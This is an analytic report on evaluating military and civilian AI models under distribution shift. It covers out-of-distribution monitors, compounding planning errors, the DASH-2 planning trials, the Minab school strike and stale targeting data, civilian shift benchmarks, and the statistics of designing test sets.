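Safety engineers still have good reason to want monitors. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hodge and colleagues point out that its claims hold only within that environment, so someone has to notice when the system leaves it, which testing before deployment can't do. They also want developers to plan what happens after an alert, including the immediate response and how to repair the problem.

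The monitor learns what is familiar from the same unrepresentative data as the model. If the model relies on a shortcut such as the gravel under the tanks, the monitor will accept an unknown launcher on gravel and flag an ordinary tank on grass. The network may also have discarded the details that would reveal a new vehicle, because they didn't help it tell the known ones apart. The 5 percent rate of needless flags holds only in conditions like those of the reference set, so in the first snow the monitor could flag nearly everything.

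This objection is right about the monitor's measured performance, but it doesn't make the monitor useless. A model trained only on desert data will be unreliable at identifying tanks in snow, but the monitor needs only desert data for reference to detect that snow is new. If it flags nearly everything that morning, the warning is useful, provided the force has another way to find targets.

The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence than an alert, because the conditions may be familiar or the monitor may share the model's blind spot. Some checks don't rely on features the monitor shares with the model. For example, software can compare the flight log with the training records and raise an alert when the angle, sensor, region or season is new, as Shaya proposes for angles. That won't reveal a new type of launcher in a familiar valley. To estimate how often a monitor misses such vehicles,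 testers need images of vehicles that neither the monitor's developers nor the model's developers have used, including some that closely resemble known vehicles.

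## Does the same problem affect models that plan and recommend?

Some military software both finds objects and suggests what to do about them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a March 2026 talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He said that the Maven Smart System picked the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Distribution shift affects such software too, and a test can differ from the field in more ways because the input is a whole situation instead of an image.

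### What has to resemble the field

A planning test needs realistic targets, weapons and weather. It also needs databases with realistic gaps and errors, and an opponent who behaves like the real one.

Testers can easily overlook the databases that planning software relies on. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, study two jobs that such software could speed up: supplying artillery units with ammunition and scheduling air missions, which now takes 72 hours. They find that the main obstacle is getting the data, much of which is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units keep in their own formats. A tester who combines those spreadsheets into one accurate file before a trial removes much of the difficulty that the software would face in use. If a battery reported its stock yesterday and has since fired half of it, software that scored well on accurate stocks may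 send the next truck to the wrong place. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want these systems to take in new kinds of data that appear during an operation, which no earlier test can have included.

The simulated enemy's behavior matters just as much. A plan that takes two hours to carry out looks fine if the simulated enemy leaves its launchers in place all day, but it fails against an enemy that moves them every 20 minutes.

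Scoring is also harder, because a situation may have several good plans, whereas a picture of a tank has one correct label. Testers therefore have to simulate each plan or ask experts whether it would work. Exercises are also expensive, so there are few of them. A planner that succeeds in all 20 of its exercises could still fail in up to about 14 percent of similar situations, at the 95 percent confidence level. Generating a hundred plans for each exercise would barely narrow that range, because the planner would still have been tested in only 20 situations.

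### How errors compound

A model that acts in sequence partly determines its own inputs, whereas a recognition model's error on one photograph does not change the next one. If a model steering a drone turns slightly too early, the next picture may show a street that its training flights never covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for a model that learns by imitating an expert. Let *e* be the model's chance of a mistake per step in the situations the expert gets into, and *T* the number of steps, each of which costs at most 1 if it goes wrong. The chance of a first mistake at any particular step is at most *e*. In the worst case the model never recovers, so that mistake spoils up to *T* steps. Adding this up over all *T* steps gives

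extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T · (e · T) = T²e

Suppose a model errs once in 1,000 steps. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, it gets an average of 0.1 steps wrong in a task of 100 steps and 0.2 in a task of 200. If it never recovers, it gets about 5 wrong in the shorter task and 19 in the longer one, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of errors. A test on single steps from the expert's own runs gives 99.9 percent accuracy whether or not the model recovers, so testers can tell the difference only by letting the model run the whole task.

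T²e is an upper bound, and many models will do better. If a model typically recovers within five steps, its total error is about 5Te, which grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Developers can help a model learn to recover by letting it act in a simulator, asking an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and training it on the answers.

The result doesn't apply directly to software that writes a whole plan at once and then stops, but such a plan can still fail in a similar way if its later steps depend on earlier ones. If the first wave of aircraft misses a radar, every later wave flies into the radar's view unless somebody changes the plan.

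### Robots in changed conditions

Public evidence is better for robots than for military planning models. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The robot does tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. The benchmark makes 22 kinds of change before a task starts and 20 kinds while the robot is working, such as moving the basket, blocking the camera's view or delaying the video.

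| Conditions | Success rates of the 17 policies | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 64–98% | – |
| Changed before the task | 34–71% | 32 points |
| Changed during the task | 35–82% | 26.5 points |

Some of the failures suggest that the policies had learned a routine instead of a task. They still made the grasping movement after the researchers removed the object, and moved almost identically when the instruction was replaced with meaningless text. According to the paper, this doesn't prove memorisation.

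On average, changes during a task did less harm than changes before it, even though the robot has to notice them and correct itself. But the two lists contain different changes, so the averages aren't comparable. Matched changes gave mixed results. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 57 percent of the time when the container had moved before the task and 29 percent when it moved during it. When the camera changed, the policy succeeded 6 percent of the time if the change came before the task and 61 percent if it came during it, perhaps because the robot had already done the part that needed the original view.

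The benchmark scores whole tasks, so its results include any compounding of errors, but they don't separate the effect of compounding from that of the first mistake. It also has only eight test tasks, and controlling a robot arm is very different from planning in a military headquarters. The exact drops are therefore weak evidence about military planners. But they are good evidence that policies that act step by step can score above 90 percent in familiar conditions and still lose a large part of that score when conditions change.

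### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force ran an experiment called DASH-2 near Las Vegas in summer 2025. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matches aircraft and weapons to targets. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped lead the DASH series, said the software produced ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was about 400 times faster per plan.

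Some of the plans would not have worked. In Claude's example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software picked a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. He blamed a development time too short to build in all the relevant factors and checks. This is an omission in the software rather than a shift in its data, but a test could easily have missed it, because ignoring clouds does not worsen the software's choices when skies are clear.

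The 400-fold figure counts every plan, workable or not, and Claude did not say what share of either side's plans were workable. If half of the software's plans and all of the staff's were workable, the software would still have produced workable plans 200 times faster. But someone would have to check the software's plans to find the workable ones. If an expert needs two minutes per plan, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write three. Claude described the errors as subtle, which makes quick checking less plausible.

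The experiment compared human teams with teams that used the software, which is the more useful comparison. But the published figures compare the software's time with the staff's and leave out how long a combined team needed to reach a plan it trusted. The accounts also omit the number of scenarios and the kinds of target, so outsiders can't judge how closely the scenarios resembled a war.

The Air Force had claimed a sevenfold speed-up for DASH-1, held earlier that year, with no more mistakes than humans made. DASH-3 was under way by late September 2025, and Claude expected another sprint in early 2026. He was confident that later tools would make fewer errors. Faster plans alone would not change this assessment, but results from those sprints would if they gave the share of workable plans from humans and from the AI tools, in the same scenarios and with checking time included.

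### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

The school had once been inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images that dates the wall between the school and the compound to 2013–2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch, but American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

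The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that at least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, in a tool with no link to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times without updating that database, which dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The problem is older than Maven. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old, and updating several thousand targets in North Korea later took more than a year.

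People disagree about how much AI was to blame. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were at fault for feeding Maven stale, human-curated data. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation also blame the old data, but say that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

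These accounts are largely compatible. The wrong record explains why the school was on the list, and misplaced trust in the software may help explain why nobody took it off. The evidence for the wrong record is much stronger, since satellite images and several news organisations' sources support it. The claim that staff relied too much on the software comes from unnamed officials describing an unpublished report, and the officials could not explain why staff expected Maven to catch such errors.

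There were other chances to catch the mistake. The same officials say that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Commanders can also order an extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it is unclear whether they did.

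The Pentagon has not published its findings. In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the investigation was nearly complete and that officials planned to withhold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon said officially that the investigation was continuing. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission had already concluded that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

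### Why a recognition test would have missed it

Maven's accuracy at recognising objects has little bearing on this case because, by these accounts, the site entered Maven already classified, and no model had to identify the building from an image. The label "military facility" had once been correct but no longer was, which is concept shift in the records.

If testers had labeled the site using the targeting database, a recognition test would have counted the error as correct, as happens whenever a model and its labels share a mistake. A test of planning software would have had the same flaw. Given a record that described the site as a naval facility, the software could choose a suitable missile and a sound route, and experts who saw only that record would approve the plan.

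Making a model better at recognising tanks doesn't reduce this kind of error. If 1 percent of sites change their use each year, a list of 1,000 records that nobody has checked for seven years would contain about 68 errors.

Testers can measure the problem by drawing a random sample of records and comparing each with recent images and public sources, such as the website that the school in Minab had. They can also plant stale records in an exercise, such as a clinic listed as a barracks, and see whether software or staff catch them. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature has already caught some anomalies. Testers could run it on a mix of planted and valid records to measure how many stale records it misses and how often it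 wrongly flags valid ones.

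## What does civilian machine learning research show about predicting performance after a shift?

Civilian researchers publish their test sets, so anyone can run a model on new data and measure how much accuracy it loses. Researchers have done this with thousands of models since 2019.

### A second ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning models against the same ImageNet photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the models' scores would hold on new photographs from the same source. They collected images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Paid workers then followed the original instructions to select images for a new test set of 10,000.

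Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. The model with the best original score dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. Sampling error can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it is at most about one point either way.

The obvious suspect was overfitting to the old test images. But in that case the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. The ranking of models also barely changed. A straight line fits the results well:

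new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scored 70 percent on the old images would get about 57.5 percent on the new ones, and one that scored 80 percent would get about 68.6 percent.

Scores most likely fell by more than ten points because a small difference in how workers picked photographs made the new images slightly harder, even though the team had tried to avoid any difference. When the team kept only the easiest of its candidate images, the models scored almost as well as they had on the original test. An army that collects a second test set at the same range, with the same instructions, could see a similar drop even if neither the model nor the enemy has changed.

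### Satellite images by region and year

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. In the one closest to military work, a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building and land use. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002–2013. The two test sets cover other locations, one with images from the same years and one with images from 2016–2018.

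| Region | Accuracy, 2002–2013 images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 images |
|---|---|---|
| All regions | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |

Average accuracy fell by less than 7 points, while accuracy in Africa fell by 37. A user there would not have seen the problem in either the early results for Africa or the later average. A shortage of training images doesn't fully explain the drop, because Oceania also had few and still had the best later score. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa has a different mix of buildings and may have changed more over the period.

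To check whether the later images were harder to classify, the team trained a second model on the same number of images, half of them from 2013–2018, and tested both models on the same later images. In the worst region, the second model's accuracy was 48.6 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for the first, so the age of the training data caused much of the loss. Three training methods designed to cope with distribution shift did no better than ordinary training.

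These figures are weak evidence of how often shifts cause large drops, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which performance fell substantially. They left out several real shifts that had little effect, including a change in driving location for a model that recognised objects seen from cars.

### Equal in the test, unequal in use

Two models with the same score can also respond differently to the same shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting parameters and the order of the training images.

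| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores on pixelated images followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about ten points apart. A copy's score on ordinary images barely helped predict its score on the altered images.

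D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. The training data and the test allow many different solutions, and which one a network learns depends on chance. If every tank in a dataset stands on gravel, one copy may rely mostly on the gravel and another mostly on the tank, and both can get perfect scores. This differs from a dataset in which the shortcut improves the score. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, so a model that uses the ink will score higher than one that uses only the skin, and every copy will tend to learn the same shortcut.

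The team found the same problem in a model for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed similarly on images from the four types of camera used in training but varied more on images from a fifth, new type. Two copies with nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras had clearly different calibration on the new one. There were only 287 images from that camera, but the result matters for forces that retrain often, because a retrained model can match its predecessor's score on the old test and still behave differently in the next theatre.

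### Accuracy on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that accuracy after a shift is often more predictable than the work on random seeds might suggest. The researchers trained over 3,000 models of many designs and plotted each model's accuracy before a shift against its accuracy after it. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a line. On the satellite task, accuracy before the shift explained 98.4 percent of the variation in worst-region accuracy after it across 162 models.

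The line is straight only after a transformation, written Φ⁻¹, that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 97.7 percent into about 2. Miller and colleagues prove that a line appears in a simple case with two classes whose features follow bell curves. If the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the spread within each class by γ, then

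Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

With a ratio of 0.7, a model that scored 90 percent before the shift would score about 82 percent after it, and one that scored 99 percent would score about 95 percent. Models that score higher before the shift still score higher after it, so a buyer could use the old test to choose between them.

However, a tester can't know the slope in advance. To find it this way, the tester needs to score several models on labelled images from the new setting. The tester can then use the line to predict how other models will do there.

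For some shifts, accuracy on familiar data does not reliably predict accuracy on new data. In one medical task, models look for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that was not in the training data and that stains and scans its samples differently. Models that were 95 percent accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50 percent, no better than chance, to 95 percent at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation.

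Models with better test scores can even do worse in use. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to cause this, and that shortcuts can contribute to it. Military datasets often have both wrong labels and shortcuts, so an army shouldn't assume that its best-scoring model will still be the best after a move. For example, the landmine detector that came first in Italy came 15th in the United States.

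### Have large pretrained models closed the gap?

Developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a large, general collection of images. D'Amour and colleagues also tested such a model, pretrained on about 300 million images. It scored 52.0 percent on photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, about twice the ordinary network's 25.9 percent. That was still far below its 86.2 percent on standard ImageNet, and copies trained with different random seeds still varied more on the unusual photographs than on the standard ones.

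Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy both before and after the shift. On the satellite task, the pretrained models stayed on the same line as the others, so they were more accurate but no more robust than their ordinary test scores implied. On photographs from wildlife cameras, pretraining changed the line. The team guesses, but did not test, that ImageNet's varied camera angles help a model cope with a new wildlife camera but are less useful for satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. If so, pretraining on ordinary photographs may help a ground robot more than a satellite model.

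More recent evidence on overhead images is thin. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) adapts four versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images with captions, to the satellite task. It reports that a new training method makes them consistently more robust, though this doesn't mean that the gap has closed. The paper also describes the data as split by country, with over 340,000 training images. This conflicts with Koh and colleagues' description of their own dataset, so the two sets of scores can't safely be compared. Large pretrained models have clearly raised accuracy after a shift, but these studies don't show that the newest ones can be evaluated without test images from the place of use.

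### Estimating accuracy without labels

An army that arrives in a new theatre will soon have thousands of images, but few of them will be labelled. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating a model's accuracy from the unlabelled images.

| Method | What it needs from the new setting | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting old test results | Unlabelled images | The old test contains every kind of new image, and the model errs equally often on each kind in both settings |
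| Average confidence | Unlabelled images | The model stays calibrated |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled images and several models | Accuracy lies on a line, and agreement follows the same line |
| Generated images | Enough images to train a generator | The generator changes what the real shift changes and little else |

Every method needs such assumptions. Suppose a model labels 100 shapes on an airfield as bombers. If all of them are real bombers, its accuracy is 100 percent, and if all of them are convincing painted decoys, it is zero. The images look the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the images must give the same estimate for both.

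The simplest way to estimate accuracy on new images is to average the model's confidence. If it averages 0.8 over 10,000 new images, the estimated accuracy is 80 percent. A refinement uses labelled test data to set a confidence threshold. If the model was 87 percent accurate on the test data, the tester picks the confidence that 87 percent of test images exceeded. If only 60 percent of the new images exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy is 60 percent. Either method would have failed on the overconfident Air Force program. With the retinal models, the same method could also work for one copy and fail for another with the same test score.

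*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses several models instead. The tester measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on the old test images and on the new ones, which doesn't require labels for the new images. When the models' accuracies on the old and new images fall along a line, their agreement rates tend to fall along nearly the same line, so the tester can find the slope from agreement and use it to predict accuracy on the new images. Like an ensemble, the method fails if the models share a shortcut.

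### Road tests in different weeks

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied reweighting to self-driving cars in real traffic. The goal was to use one week's results to estimate how often the same version of the driving software would produce an uncomfortable ride in a later week.

The team used a neural network to summarise each short stretch of driving as 64 numbers, and trained a classifier to predict from those numbers which week a stretch came from. They also looked for groups of similar scenes that were more common in one week than in the other. One such group was large vehicles cutting in. The team then reweighted the first week's results to match the later week's mix of scenes.

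The reweighted estimates for two later weeks had relative errors of 0.96 and 0.50 percent. If one scene in ten was uncomfortable, a relative error of 0.96 percent would be only about 0.1 percentage points.

This is good evidence that reweighting works for small shifts. The classifier could barely tell the weeks apart, and was right 53 percent of the time when guessing would give 50. For different regions it was right 66.5 percent of the time, and the team's method stops attempting a local correction at about 60 percent. The accurate estimates therefore don't show that the method could handle even a move between regions of civilian traffic.

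The task also suited the method unusually well, because the discomfort score comes from the movements of the car and the vehicles around it, which the 64 numbers also summarise. Scenes with similar numbers should therefore have similar discomfort scores in any week. By contrast, a summary of a tank photograph may not contain the information that explains why a recognition model fails.

### Redrawing X-rays for another scanner

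A simulated stress test alters old, labelled images to imitate the new setting. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, trained a generator to redraw a chest X-ray as if a different make of scanner had taken it, while largely preserving the patient's anatomy. The original diagnosis label therefore still applies. They compared each pneumonia detector's change in performance on the redrawn images with its change on real images from the other scanner.

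| Shift | Model tests in which the predicted direction was right | Correlation with the real changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, other scanner | 100% | 0.93 |
| Chest X-ray, other recorded sex | 83% | 0.85 |
| Mammogram, other scanner | 96% | 0.69 |

Simple alterations such as blur or higher contrast predicted performance less well. For the scanner shift in chest X-rays, the best of them had a correlation of 0.30. Detectors got worse on one make of scanner and better on the other, so a tester who always predicted a decline would have been wrong about half the time.

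The generated images were less reliable for predicting the size of the change. They underestimated the losses in the mammogram tests, especially for the Senograph 2000D scanner, where their average error was barely smaller than that of the simple alterations. The 100 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 18 model tests covered only two scanner shifts.

The generator was trained on images from the target scanners, but not on their diagnoses or on the test patients. A hospital could therefore use this method only once it had images from a new scanner. The team also matched the share of patients with pneumonia in the real and redrawn sets, so the results concern covariate shift, not prevalence shift.

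### How much carries over to defence?

The mechanisms should also apply to military systems, because military developers train similar networks in similar ways. Radar networks learn to rely on the ground around a vehicle, much as a medical model learns to rely on ink marks. The explanation of underspecification also applies regardless of what the images show.

The accuracy losses measured in civilian studies can't be used to estimate the size of a military system's loss. They vary widely even between civilian tasks: accuracy fell by about 11 points on new ImageNet photographs and 37 points on satellite images of Africa, while some models lost nothing at a new hospital. A military system could lose less if the force has tested its own sensor at the viewing angle and over the terrain expected in use, or much more if the enemy has changed its vehicles.

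Civilian researchers can also go back for more data. Recht and colleagues returned to Flickr for more images, and Lu and colleagues had about 177,000 recorded scenes of vehicles cutting in, with discomfort measured by software on each car. An army can't collect new images of enemy launchers on demand, and it often never learns whether a detection was correct.

Even in peacetime, a large amount of data may not be enough to measure safety. Lin and colleagues discuss an analysis that compared the crashes of Waymo's driverless cars over 7.14 million miles with those expected of human drivers. But severe crashes are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety can take hundreds of millions of miles. Crash reports alone don't give a crash rate, because they omit how far the cars drove. Strike records have the same weakness, because they list the targets a force attacked but not the ones its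 detector missed.

The biggest difference is that military systems face an opponent who tries to defeat them. Scanner manufacturers don't change their machines to fool a pneumonia model, and most drivers don't study a self-driving car's software to disrupt its driving. Miller and colleagues' proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. They point out that if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift, the relationship between accuracy before and after it can be far from linear. An enemy who only watches which trucks get hit knows less than that adversary, but the changes it makes still depend on the detector.

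Civilian methods are therefore most promising for changes an army makes itself, such as fitting a new camera. The army could train an image generator on the new camera's pictures of its own trucks, then use it to redraw old, labelled pictures of enemy tanks as the new camera might record them. It would still need some real pictures of tanks from the new camera to check the result, and the redrawn pictures would show only the camouflage that appeared in the old ones.

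## How can a test set be built and reported so that it says something about the field?

Methods that estimate accuracy without labels can reduce the number of labelled images a force needs, but it will still need some. No force can photograph every target in every condition, so testers have to choose which conditions to cover and how many trials to run in each, and tell the buyer what they left out.

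### A list of conditions

Building a test set starts with describing the intended use as a list of conditions, with the share of missions expected in each. "Find armoured vehicles in eastern Europe" is too vague to test. A usable list gives the terrain, season, weather and light, the sensors and their viewing angles, the target types, and the civilian vehicles likely to be nearby. Each combination of conditions, such as snow, dusk and an oblique view, is a *stratum*.

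Project Maven started without such a list. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), its models had no formal performance requirements. Acceptance depended mainly on whether Maven's team and the operational users agreed that a model had done well enough under operational conditions, compared with existing systems. That was a sensible way to get early models into use, but a unit in another theatre can learn very little from such an agreement.

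Testers then record the sensor and flight data for every image, along with the terrain, season, weather, light, the target's state, and how the annotator knew what the target was. This lets them count the trials in each stratum and compare the counts with the list.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has paid for software that helps testers assess their data, as part of a set of test tools called JATIC. One tool, DataEval, finds duplicates and outliers, and under its guidance, testers should check that their images match the expected sensors, camera angles, weather, lighting and environments. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists functions that look for correlations a model could use as shortcuts, and others that measure how operational data differ from training data.

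The software's "coverage" measure is easy to misread because it can't detect conditions that are missing from the dataset entirely. OpenTeams' *dataeval Bias Tutorial* explains that it counts how many other images in the dataset closely resemble a given image, and marks an image with few neighbours as under-represented. It would probably flag a lone snow photograph among 10,000 desert ones, but if the dataset contained no snow, there would be no snow image to flag. Evaluators can find that gap only by comparing the dataset with the list of conditions.

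### Holding out whole theatres, seasons and sensors

A random split puts images from the same places and days in both the training and test data. Testers can instead withhold from training every image from one theatre, one winter or one camera, so that the test measures performance under a change the force expects to encounter. Withholding everything collected after a certain date tests how well the model performs as its training data ages.

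Withholding one condition at a time from the training data helps to separate the causes of a loss in accuracy. If a new theatre lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points and a new camera lowers it by 3, the force should spend its next collection budget on data from more theatres. It should also run one test in which the theatre, season and camera all differ from those in training, because a deployment often changes several of these at once and the combined loss may exceed the sum of the separate losses.

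With data from five theatres, a developer can train five models, leaving out a different theatre each time and testing the model on it. The five scores estimate how well models built this way perform in a new theatre. But if the developer then trains a final model on all five theatres, that model hasn't been tested in a new one. Testing it requires keeping a theatre out of training permanently and giving up what the model could have learned from those images. Five theatres are also a small sample, however many images each contains. If the score drops by 4, 7, 12, 25 and 38 points in the five left-out theatres, the drop in a sixth is hard to predict.

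Even this kind of split will not reveal a shortcut that is the same at every site, such as concrete under every tank, so a background-only control is still worth running.

### Three hundred trials per stratum

The 3/*n* bound for false alarms applies to any kind of failure. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

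(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

Five terrains, four seasons, three light levels and four sensors make 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 strata. At 300 trials per stratum, the test needs 72,000 labelled trials. If it also distinguishes between ten types of target, it needs 720,000.

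Labelling the data takes less time than arranging the vehicles. At a minute per label, 72,000 labels take 1,200 hours. Even if one aircraft carries all four sensors, the testers have to arrange vehicles on the ground 18,000 times. At 20 minutes each, that takes 6,000 hours, or about three working years at a single range.

A model also has to be much better than 99 percent reliable to pass. To have an even chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, it needs a true failure rate of about 0.23 percent. For an even chance of getting through all 72,000, it needs a rate of about 0.001 percent. If testers allow one failure, they need about 475 trials for the same 1 percent bound, and if they allow three, they need about 775.

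Few recognition models come near these rates outside familiar conditions, so a looser target is usually more sensible. Thirty trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 10 percent, which reduces the total to 7,200 trials. If the model is likely to fail more often than that, testers can estimate its failure rate instead. With 100 trials in a stratum, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points at a failure rate of 10 percent and 9 points at 30 percent.

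### Why 300 frames are not 300 trials

A drone that films a tank for ten seconds at 30 frames a second produces 300 nearly identical frames, so the model's errors on them tend to coincide. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors in different frames are unrelated and 1 if the model gets all the frames right or all of them wrong. The number of independent trials that *m* frames are worth is roughly

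m / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

With a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames provide about as much information as one independent trial. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they provide only as much as about ten. A tester who counted them as 300 independent trials would claim a failure rate below 1 percent from data on one tank in one place.

Separate flights don't fully solve this. Three hundred flights over the same tank on one snowy afternoon are good evidence about that tank on that afternoon. To learn about tanks in snow, testers need several vehicles, sites and days. A test report should therefore give the number of vehicles, sites, days and flights in each stratum, as well as the number of images.

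### Testing fewer combinations

Some of the 240 strata, such as snow in a tropical jungle, don't exist and don't need testing. Testers can reduce the rest with a designed experiment, which selects a few combinations that provide as much information as possible. Combinatorial testing, for example, covers every pair of conditions at least once, so snow has to appear with every light level and every sensor, but not with every combination of light level and sensor.

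| Design | Strata tested | Trials at 300 each | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 240 | 72,000 | Nothing about how conditions combine |
| Every set of three conditions | 80 | 24,000 | No failure depends on all four conditions together |
| Every pair of conditions | 20 | 6,000 | No failure depends on three or more conditions together |

The pairwise design is good at finding failures but doesn't give a bound for the 220 strata it skips. For those, testers can fit a statistical model. A common choice, logistic regression, assumes that each condition shifts the log-odds of failure by a fixed amount:

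log [p / (1 − p)] = baseline + terrain + season + light + sensor

This model has 13 unknowns instead of 240. If it is right, about 3,900 well-spread trials give roughly the same average precision as 72,000 trials analysed stratum by stratum. Adding a separate effect for every pair of conditions raises the number of unknowns to 66 and the number of trials needed to about 19,800.

Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of trucks on a summer day, which is odds of 1 to 19. If winter multiplies the odds of a miss by 4 and dusk multiplies them by 3, then without any trials in those conditions, the formula predicts odds of 12 to 19 at dusk in winter, or a 39 percent miss rate.

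The prediction fails if the conditions interact. A thermal camera might work well on winter days and summer evenings but lose trucks on winter evenings, if that is when thermal crossover happens. Testers can check for this by running full trials in a few randomly chosen strata that they left out of the fit. If the formula predicts the results there badly, they shouldn't trust it for the strata they didn't test. The formula also can't predict performance in jungle if no trial took place there.

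### A report with the empty rows left in

Here is how an invented test of a detector might look:

| Stratum | Expected share of use | Independent trials | Recall | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, day | 30% | 300 | 94% | 91–96% |
| Desert, dusk | 10% | 120 | 84% | 77–90% |
| Forest, day | 30% | 150 | 78% | 71–84% |
| Snow, day | 20% | 40 | 55% | 40–69% |
| Snow, dusk | 10% | 0 | Unknown | 0–100% |

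Average recall over all 610 trials is 86 percent, which is probably the figure a vendor would advertise. Weighted by expected use, recall is between 71 and 81 percent, depending on recall in snow at dusk, and sampling error widens that range a little. The lowest measured figure is 55 percent. For a commander heading north in January, the two snow rows are far more useful than the average.

When a test set has many small strata, at least one will score badly by chance. If a model's true detection rate is exactly 90 percent in all 240 strata, and testers run 30 trials in each, the worst stratum will probably score 73 percent or less. Testers should therefore repeat the worst few strata with new trials before anyone redesigns the model. If a stratum's score recovers, the low result was probably due to chance.

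### What official guidance asks for

In 2023 the National Academies found that the Pentagon's operational test office had published no department-wide guidance on testing AI. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect that December, supplies much of the missing guidance. Britain's main rules are in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936.

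| | US manual | British JSP 936 |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the final test data | Testers, who withhold them from developers | A separate verification team |
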